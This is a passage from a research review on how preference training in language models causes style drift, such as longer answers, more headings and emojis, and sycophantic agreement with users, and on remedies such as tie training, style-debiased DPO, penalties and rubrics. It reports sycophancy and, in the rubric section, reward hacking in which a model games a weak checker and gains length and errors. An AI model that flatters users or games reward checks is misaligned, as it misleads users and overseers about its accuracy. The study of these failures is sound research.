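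Another study of OLMo 3 seems to contradict these results. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with short objections such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO, and the rate then stayed about level.

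Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. The fine-tuned model already gave in 61% of the time to rebuttals that escalated to detailed justifications and citations, which left less room for an increase. Before DPO, short objections rarely succeeded on questions that every tested model had answered correctly.

The cause of the jump from 12% to 32% fits the hypothesis poorly. Almost half of OLMo 3's preference pairs were labeled with a shortcut that always declared the larger of two models the winner. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer in these pairs, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo 3's rate to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. The other main part of the data, in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 models, produced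 less than half of the full increase.

The pairs that taught the most sycophancy were therefore ones with an unusually wide gap in quality. They also didn't openly reward agreement. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. OLMo 3 seems to have become more like the larger model in general, including in its sycophancy, which hardly appears in the training text.

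Blank and colleagues couldn't remove the effect by filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious pairs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 pairs made only a slight difference. In Tülu 3, where a language model judged answers from many sources, the rate fell slightly during DPO, but it more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with pairs from the two Qwen3 models.

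Researchers disagree about where sycophancy starts partly because they treat it as one behavior. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how strongly a suggestion pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 overturns an answer that leads by 1 but not one that leads by 2. Because post-training makes models hold their answers more firmly, a model can change its answers less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

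In a study of 13 checkpoints from five model families, even models with only pretraining were swayed by a claim in the prompt, and more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Dropping an answer because the user objected was largely absent from those models but appeared in every model with post-training. Preference training therefore can't have created the susceptibility to claims in the prompt, but it may have contributed to models giving in when users object.

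*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked 30 model lineages across 741 checkpoints. The researchers used moral questions, wrote the model's first answer themselves, and then presented an opposing opinion. Between pretraining and release, the chance that a model would abandon the first answer typically changed by about 11 percentage points. It rose in some lineages and fell in others.

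The questions on which a model gave in changed much more. For six released models, the pretrained version was a poor guide to which questions would be weak spots, while the version after DPO predicted most of them. Some of that advantage is expected, because DPO is the last or nearly the last training step before release. But models that shared a pretrained base and then went through different post-training also gave in on different questions, so post-training can change a model's weak spots substantially even when the average stays stable.

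Recent evaluations of frontier models don't suggest that sycophancy keeps rising as models improve. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's automated audit, which scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement and contrition from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, over roughly 4,000 investigations each. The difference is small and the figures have no error bars. A company that tests for sycophancy presumably also trains against it, so a low score doesn't show that the pressure toward sycophancy has gone away.

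### Rival explanations

Each of these cases has at least one explanation that doesn't depend on quality saturation. Shapira and colleagues point out that most of the evidence linking preference training to sycophancy is observational and doesn't separate the possible causes. But the explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Case that fits it best |
|---|---|---|
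| Secondary preferences at near-ties | Drift accelerates as quality gaps close | Iterative DPO, though nobody reported the gaps |
| Reward-model error | The reward rises while people, or a second reward model, disagree | Version 12 of Meta's chat model |
| Deliberate product choice | Drift starts with a planned change in style or reward | The GPT-4o update |
| Real user demand | Users still prefer the new style after long use | Version 11 of Meta's chat model, over one week |
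| Bias from earlier stages | The behavior is present before preference training | Agreement with users' opinions in open models |

Reward-model error is the strongest alternative explanation for the drift in length and formatting. The English annotators in HelpSteer3 saw answers averaging roughly 2,000 characters and chose the slightly longer ones, which doesn't show that they wanted 13,000. The reward model extended their preference far beyond the lengths it had been trained on, and training then pushed answers to those lengths. Showing the same annotators the old and new answers would test this directly. If they preferred the new, longer answers, their taste would explain the drift. If they rejected them, reward-model error would explain it, although a secondary preference would still have started the process.

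Deliberate product choices almost completely explain some cases. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to have a more intuitive personality, and it rewarded playfulness in the "Nerdy" setting, where creature words first became common. In both cases, developers asked for a style and got too much of it, which could happen at any level of answer quality.

The user-demand explanation conflicts with the hypothesis mainly on claim (d), that drift makes models worse. If people keep choosing warm, well-formatted answers because they enjoy them or find them easier to read, then raters' preferences reflect what users want. But the evidence for this explanation covers short periods. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the new GPT-4o, yet the company withdrew it days after the full release. Meta's tests lasted a week, which is long enough for users to notice an annoying habit but perhaps too short for them to tire of one they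 liked at first.

Bias from earlier training stages is the strongest alternative explanation for the drift in agreement, but it explains length and headings much less well. Answers in the unpenalized DPO run grew from 1,376 characters to 5,600, and Llama 3.3 used fewer than one heading per answer before its reward began to favor them. Both habits therefore grew during preference training. However, the DPO run's answers grew by half in the first round, so their growth began before quality leveled off.

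No documented case demonstrates that near-ties caused drift that began after quality had leveled off. This is limited evidence against the hypothesis, because researchers mostly studied models with 3 to 70 billion parameters that still had a lot of room to improve, while the hypothesis concerns models whose answers are usually correct already. The companies with models closest to that point publish the least about their preference data.

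### The missing experiment

To settle the question, a developer would have to record how far apart the answers are in quality, how much style influences the choices, and how the model behaves afterwards in every round of an iterated training run. Meta came close with its social chat models. It compared the style of chosen and rejected answers and tracked style in the models' outputs after each training stage, but it didn't report a measure of the quality gap that was independent of the annotators' preferences.

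To measure the quality gap, specialists would check a random sample of each round's pairs in plain text, so that layout couldn't sway them. They would record how often exactly one answer was correct and how much the answers differed in usefulness. This would also help distinguish true saturation from apparent saturation.

To measure the influence of style, researchers would repeat the test with randomly added headings in every round, using 1,000 pairs and the usual raters. With that many pairs, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points, so a rise from 57% to 65% between rounds would be easy to detect. Scoring the same pairs with the reward model would show whether it exaggerates the raters' preference for headings. Similar edits could test the influence of length and praise.

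To measure changes in behavior, the developer would give every version of the model the same held-out prompts and record accuracy, length, formatting, praise and agreement with false beliefs. The prompts should include questions the model already answers reliably and others it often gets wrong. If the hypothesis is right, style will make up a larger share of the change on the questions the model already answers reliably.

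Logging alone would still leave the cause uncertain, because many things change from round to round. The developer could therefore run three versions of the training, with the same starting model, raters, reference policy and KL coefficient:

- The first keeps using the same prompts, so that quality gaps close as the model masters them.
- The second replaces mastered prompts with harder ones, so that one answer is right and the other wrong in a steady share of pairs.
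- The third uses the same prompts as the first, but replaces the raters' choices with coin flips whenever specialists judge the two answers equally good.

If near-ties cause the drift, style should change most in the first run and much less in the third. If style drifts as far in the third run as in the first, something else must be the cause, perhaps pairs where the better answer also happens to be longer, or habits the model copies from its prompts. The second run would show whether wide quality gaps protect against drift, but its harder prompts might call for longer answers anyway, so the comparison would have to use the held-out prompts.

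The headings test would add only a few thousand judgments to a project the size of Llama 2's, which collected 1.4 million. The specialists would cost more, particularly in the third run, where they would have to look for ties in all the training pairs instead of a small sample.

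## What the remedies do and what they reveal

Nobody has published the three-run experiment, but developers have tried many ways to keep style from dominating preference training. Each remedy changes one step in the chain, so its results are evidence of how much that step matters.

### Leaving out the closest pairs

The simplest remedy is to drop near-ties. For Llama 3, Meta trained on pairs in which annotators had marked the chosen answer "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. For Qwen2, Alibaba sampled several answers to each prompt and paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes both rules and tests what happens when near-ties are kept in the training data.

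A translation model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training lowered translation quality in nearly every comparison. A similar test on summaries gave the same result.

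That justifies filtering out tied pairs, but for a reason that has little to do with style. When two answers each deserve to win half the time, the ideal DPO policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between them. The tied pairs therefore mostly limited how far training moved the model from its reference, and the model trained with them did end up closer to it. The winners were chosen by BLEURT score, so the experiment can't show what human tastes would have added.

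A filter can also select for style. Qwen2's rule selects the largest difference in reward, whatever causes it. If the reward is the sum of independent, normally distributed quality and style scores, quality accounts for a share $\sigma_q^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_s^2)$ of the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers. That share is 90% when quality varies three times as much as style, but only 8% when it varies 0.3 times as much. Near saturation, the pairs with the largest reward gaps would mostly be the ones that differ most in style.

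Leaving near-ties out of training also doesn't make a model indifferent to them. After DPO on clear pairs alone, the reward differences that Chen and colleagues measured on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of about 13 at a β of 0.1. A difference of 5 already corresponds to 99% confidence that one answer is better. The model therefore had strong preferences between answers that were equal by construction, and its training had included nothing to correct them.

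Their alternative is to keep the ties and let the model predict them. One of their two DPO variants uses Davidson's formula. The other uses a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper, in which a judge declares a tie unless the difference exceeds a threshold $a$:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(d-a), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1-\sigma(d-a)-\sigma(-d-a)$$

Here $d$ is the difference in reward. The researchers set $a$ to log 3, so that answers with equal rewards tie half the time. A tie is most probable when $d$ is zero, so training on a tied pair pulls the two rewards together. Both variants performed about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs while staying closer to the reference policy, and the spread of reward differences on new ties fell from 13 to 2 or less. The study did not measure style features, so it does not show which habits training on ties would prevent.

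### Tie training

Moya and colleagues, who proved that DPO generally gives some weight to irrelevant features, propose adding pairs of equally good answers to the dataset and choosing each winner by coin flip. This remedy leaves the loss unchanged.

Random labels can still change the reward, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the reward orders wrongly. Suppose the reward currently gives 2 points for headings, and two equally good answers differ only in that one has them. If the random label favors the answer with headings, DPO raises the bonus with a weight of 0.12. If it favors the plain answer, DPO lowers the bonus with a weight of 0.88. Both labels are equally likely, so the bonus goes down on average.

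For a pair whose rewards differ by $m$, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The loss on a pair labeled as a tie has slope $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two rewards. The slope is zero only at $m=0$, so training on the pair pushes the rewards toward each other until they are equal. Because the answers don't differ in quality, training can reduce the loss only by shrinking the weight on whatever does differ, including features that nobody has thought of.

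The ordinary comparisons in the dataset still push the other way, so the weight settles somewhere above zero. In the simplest case, Moya and colleagues show that it shrinks to at most this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)\tau}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary comparisons, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are the mean squared differences in irrelevant features among ordinary pairs and ties. If 30% of comparisons are ties and they differ as much as ordinary pairs, up to 70% of the weight can remain. If the ties' mean squared difference is five times as large, at most 32% remains. The formula relies on the same assumption of small score differences as the theorem about irrelevant features.

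The hotel experiment demonstrates this best. A model trained with ordinary DPO chose the better hotel 64% of the time when irrelevant attributes such as lobby size favored the worse one. Adding 30% ties with strongly contrasting attributes raised this to 87%, while accuracy on hotels like those in training stayed at 92%. The same number of ties with little contrast raised the 64% only to 77%, so the extra data can't explain the whole gain. In the small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

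The tie-trained model did worse on hotels whose irrelevant attributes were uncorrelated with value (83%) than on those where the correlation was reversed (87%). Any weight the model still gave those attributes would have made it do worse on the reversed set, so the test sets must also differ in some other way.

These experiments don't show that near-ties cause reliance on style. The original hotel comparisons had clear winners, and the researchers made value correlate almost perfectly with the irrelevant attributes. Ties corrected a fault that came from those comparisons, a result that fits any account of reward error.

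The researchers' practical advice is closer to the hypothesis. They warn developers against replacing the coin flip with raters' judgments of which near-equal answer is slightly better, because irrelevant features are especially likely to corrupt such fine judgments. If the raters' choices favor some feature, training will increase its weight. These judgments also offer less benefit the closer the two answers are in quality. The researchers argue for this warning but didn't test it by comparing coin flips with real raters' choices.

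Tie training can't show whether a weight came from learning error or from the raters, because it weakens even preferences that the raters really have. Suppose the ordinary pairs also contain equally good answers and raters pick the one with headings 62% of the time, which gives headings a bonus of 0.5. If pairs with coin-flip labels make up 30% of the data, answers with headings win 59% of the combined pairs and the bonus falls to 0.35.

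Randomly labeling ties also depends on someone recognizing a tie. When two answers seem equally good, one may contain an error that the rater missed, and random labels would then train the model to give such errors less weight. Missing a small difference in quality is tolerable. If the answers differ by 0.1 in quality and 1 in style, random labels push against the quality weight a tenth as strongly as against the style weight. If the quality difference is also 1, the two pushes are equally strong.

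Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties at scale. Developers can rewrite an answer so that only its length or formatting changes, but they have to name those features first. Naturally occurring ties would also cover unnamed features, but they would need careful checking.

### Choosing which ties to use

Checking ties is expensive, so using fewer of them would help. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues start from the slope of the tie loss. A tie doesn't change a model that already gives both answers the same reward, and its effect grows with the difference in reward. They train a model on the ordinary comparisons, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep the ties with the largest differences. They then train a new model on the ordinary comparisons plus the selected ties.

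On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, the model trained with 500 selected ties reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Training with 300 selected ties worked better than training with 750 random ones. In a second task, the researchers inserted emojis into pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that the safe one usually had more. When they reversed this pattern, the model trained with 500 selected ties chose correctly 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for random ties.

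The selection rule looks for tied pairs to which the model assigns very different rewards without good reason, as the DPO models trained on clear pairs did. In natural data, however, a large reward difference may reflect either the model's reliance on style or a quality difference that the person who declared the tie overlooked. Selecting the largest differences would bring many of those mistaken ties into training. The experiments avoided this problem because the researchers made every tie by editing irrelevant features of the winning answer, but the emoji task shows that much of the reliance on style can remain even with such ties.

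### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

*Style-Debiased DPO* deals with ties already in the data. To help a model recall what it had learned from a set of long stories, the researchers paired a reference answer, always labeled as chosen, with the model's own answer, always labeled as rejected. A judge model found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. Most pairs therefore contrasted two correct answers, and the label always favored the reference answer's style.

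The method reverses the label on those pairs and gives them less weight. If $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$. For example, suppose that out of 300 pairs, 100 have a wrong rejected answer and 200 have a correct one. The 200 reversed pairs count half each, so their 100 units of push away from the reference style cancel the 100 units toward it from the other pairs. The factual differences between answers do not cancel. The style cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in both groups.

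| | Questions about the stories | Questions about facts that changed over time |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| DPO with length differences removed | 57.3% | not tested |
| Style-Debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

Each story figure is the method's best result across several checkpoints and, for ordinary DPO, across learning rates as well. The new method averaged 58.6% across three random seeds, including the run in the table, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the small gain from removing length differences could be noise. The fall from 88.5% to 73.8% on changing facts is much larger, though it comes from one seed. In that dataset, 85% of the pairs differed only in style.

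When most pairs contain two correct answers, training on a consistent style difference can change the model's behavior and make it less accurate. This is some of the best evidence for the later steps of the hypothesis, but it is not evidence about raters, because a fixed rule determined the preferred answer in every pair.

The study also suggests that dropping near-ties is not enough. The researchers removed pairs whose rejected answer was correct, trying nine combinations of filter strength and learning rate, and none raised accuracy on the story questions by more than 0.6 points. The remaining pairs still contrasted one style with another. The same can happen when developers pair answers from a stronger and a weaker model.

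Style-Debiased DPO may work partly for reasons other than canceling style. Reversing a pair rewards the model for its own correct answer, and the loss includes an extra term that keeps such answers from becoming less likely. The method also led the model to write about 200 words, recalling the relevant facts before answering, whereas after the length correction it typically gave only the letter of its choice. Models often answer more accurately when they write out their reasoning, so what the method treats as style may have contributed to answer quality.

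This method requires a judge's verdict on every pair, 387,287 of them for the changing facts. Longer training also increased the share of answers to the story questions that repeated themselves up to the length limit, from 2.8% at the best checkpoint to 14% at the last.

### Penalties for features someone has named

A developer who knows which feature is growing can subtract its effect from the score. The length penalty in iterative DPO kept answers near 2,000 characters when they would otherwise have reached 5,600. Arena applies the same idea to evaluation in its style-adjusted rankings.

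A similar penalty could stop agreement with false beliefs from growing. The theorem by Shapira and colleagues implies how large it has to be:

$$\lambda = \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}$$

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scores 1, a tenth of the corrections score 3, and the other corrections score 0. With β at 2, subtracting about 0.4 from each agreeing answer's score keeps agreement at its original level. With β at 0.5, no penalty is necessary, because training already favors the excellent corrections. Someone still has to determine which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right.

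The closed-form solution implies that these penalties don't affect features independent of the ones they target. Suppose headings and bold type each add 0.2 to the score, each appears independently in half of the answers, and β is 0.1. Training raises the frequency of each to 88%. If the developer subtracts 0.2 for headings, they stay at 50%, but bold type still rises to 88%. A penalty does affect features correlated with its target, and the Arena data suggest that much of the apparent preference for lists is correlated with length. But developers have to notice an independent habit before they can penalize it, and nobody would have thought to penalize mentions of goblins before someone counted them.

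The fact that a penalty works reveals little about where the bonus came from. A length penalty shortens answers whether the reward model learned to favor length from near-ties, from clear pairs or by mistake. Monitoring has to come before any penalty, and *CharacterFlywheel* shows its value, since Meta's staff noticed the spike in emojis by counting them.

### Restoring differences in quality

If near-ties are the problem, developers could make the answers differ in quality again or help raters see the differences that remain. The Llama 3 project tried the first with harder prompts, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* tried the second with search tools and model-written notes. Neither reported whether its method reduced drift in style. There is reason to doubt that they did, because HelpSteer3's English annotators mostly expressed firm preferences, yet training on their choices still made answers three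 and a half times as long.

Automatically checkable rewards remove the rater's tie-breaking completely. If a program checks only whether the final answer is right, two correct solutions both get a reward of 1, whatever their length or layout. When every answer in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the prompt changes the policy only through any regularization, which is what a developer would want once quality has truly saturated.

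Training can still change style on prompts where some answers fail. If long solutions are right 60% of the time and short ones 40%, long solutions score 0.2 higher on average, even though the checker doesn't measure length. This may be useful because longer reasoning can help with hard problems, but the model could also start giving long answers to questions that don't need them. Other habits can grow too, as OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users' opinions did in its final training stage.

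### Rubrics that separate the best answers

Most requests have no automatic check, and rubrics are meant to supply one. A rubric lists what should count toward the score instead of penalizing what shouldn't. If no criterion mentions headings and the model that checks the answers ignores them, adding headings doesn't raise the score.

The drawback is that two good answers may satisfy the same criteria and tie. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly take the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt, ask a language model what distinguishes them, and turn the difference into a new criterion. In one example, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the original rubric. The refined rubric required the answer to say that the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer did.

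The table shows how often a model trained on each set of rubrics beat Qwen3-8B, according to GPT-4.1.

| Rubrics | General requests | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of excellent answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

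Comparing excellent answers helped more than comparing good ones. A plausible reason is that it improved the rubrics for strong answers, which the trained model increasingly produces. Comparing one pair of good answers raised agreement with GPT-4.1 on strong answers from 40.3% to 42.2%, while comparing one pair of excellent answers raised it to 45.8%. On weaker answers, the good pair helped slightly more.

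The imaging example suggests that the saturation was only apparent, because the answers differed in an important way that the original rubric couldn't detect. A developer who had declared a tie and flipped a coin would have discarded that difference. But a language model asked to find a difference will usually find one, whether or not it matters. Zhang and colleagues sorted the refinements to the health rubrics and found that the largest group, 16.7%, required explicit statements or justifications, while 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions.

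In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or avoiding something undesirable. This imbalance can be harmful. It is easy to list what a good medical answer should mention, but nearly impossible to list every way it could mislead.

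The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with GRPO. A language model checked answers against the criteria during training, and three stronger models checked them again afterwards. With GPT-4o-mini as the training checker, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores leveled off. Among the medical criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The training checker's most common mistake was to give credit when an answer met only one of several requirements in a criterion.

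A better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, fixed much of this, and the rejected share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%. But the medical answers still grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more incorrect claims. Three judge models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

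The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is sensible but favors the original model's shorter answers. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between criteria that reward inclusion and the growth in length and errors as correlational, because they didn't retrain with more weight on avoiding mistakes.

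Their finding also makes other evaluations harder to interpret. *Chasing the Tail* reported higher scores on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the rubric weight rewards answers for including something. A higher score there can therefore come with the same trade of accuracy for coverage.

Before training, the model satisfied only 27.6% of the criteria that rewarded including content, so it still had much room to improve. Its answers grew longer because the reward favored more content and seldom penalized errors. The rubric failures therefore support a general account of reward error, in which a model can drift toward length long before its answers are equally good.

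### What users might lose

Some of these methods may remove things that users value. The theory behind tie training assumes that people's preferences never depend on the features it treats as irrelevant, which is often false for layout. If headings help a reader find a step in a repair guide, versions with and without them aren't tied, and labeling them randomly would teach the model to ignore something useful. Lambert argues that style is part of an answer's value, which is a good reason to check with users before treating such pairs as ties.

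The objection is weaker when the remedy corrects a preference that training has exaggerated. When raters choose an answer that is 9% longer, they show a preference for slightly more detail at that length, and a penalty can stop answers from tripling in length while still satisfying that preference. To find out how much detail people want, a developer could show them the same content at several lengths and see where their preference reverses. The developer could then reward answers for being close to that length instead of rewarding every additional paragraph.

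Developers can also collect separate judgments of correctness and presentation. Raters' views on layout would still influence the model, but a wrong answer couldn't win because it was well formatted. The separation matters most for agreement with the user, who may enjoy hearing that a false belief is right and still be worse off for acting on it.

Where users disagree about length, penalizing long answers would please only those who want short ones. Letting users choose the length would serve both groups without requiring the reward model to favor one preference.
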